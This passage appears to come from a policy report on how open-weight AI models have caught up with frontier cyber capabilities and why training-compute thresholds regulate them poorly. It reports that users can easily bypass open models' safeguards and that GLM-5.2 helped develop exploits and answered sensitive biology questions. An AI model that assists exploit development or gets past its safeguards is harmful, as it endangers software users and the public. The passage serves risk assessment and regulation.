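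A company that sells access to a closed model can block suspicious requests and close accounts, but it loses that control once it releases the weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that users can easily bypass open models' safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

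Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the largest computing budgets to discover most dangerous abilities first. The delay before others catch up gives defenders time to prepare. In cybersecurity, a software company could use a new closed model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can exploit them. AISI's tests suggest that defenders have four to seven months for this. Users also have to install the fixes. In the Firefox test, the exploits came from the fixes themselves, so delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would help.

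Evidence of harm to the public is still limited. Epoch AI reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But polls of individuals can miss attacks on companies, and both polls came before a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes that wave as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, and also sees security teams' heavy workload as a sign that the defensive system is working.

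Cheap inference helps less where computation is a small part of the cost. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which lower token prices do not provide.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws base extra oversight of AI models on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone has tested the model. It also identifies the developers with the largest computing budgets, who are the most likely to discover new dangerous abilities first.

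A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training budgets grow. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The same threshold can miss capable models that took less computation to train. Epoch AI's estimates give this comparison:

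| Model | Release | Training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.58 × 10^25 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold even though it is much more capable than GPT-4, which is above it. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, although Grok 4's compute figure is speculative. The difference between their scores is well within the margin of error. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it first needs evidence of what the model can do.

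A model can also gain abilities after its initial training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. A regulator that had assessed only the base model would have missed the improvement in cyber ability. Including post-training in the training total helps only if it pushes the model over the regulatory threshold.

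Users can extend a model's abilities by spending more on inference, which a training threshold doesn't count. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a test of GPT-5.3 Codex on cyberattack tasks. The model's time horizon was 3.1 hours of human work with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. As tokens become cheaper, more users can afford the larger budget, even if the model doesn't change.

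A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also cover many small developers whose models pose little risk. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as those AISI and CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, measure the risk more directly. For an open-weight model, regulators would need the results before the developer releases the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.
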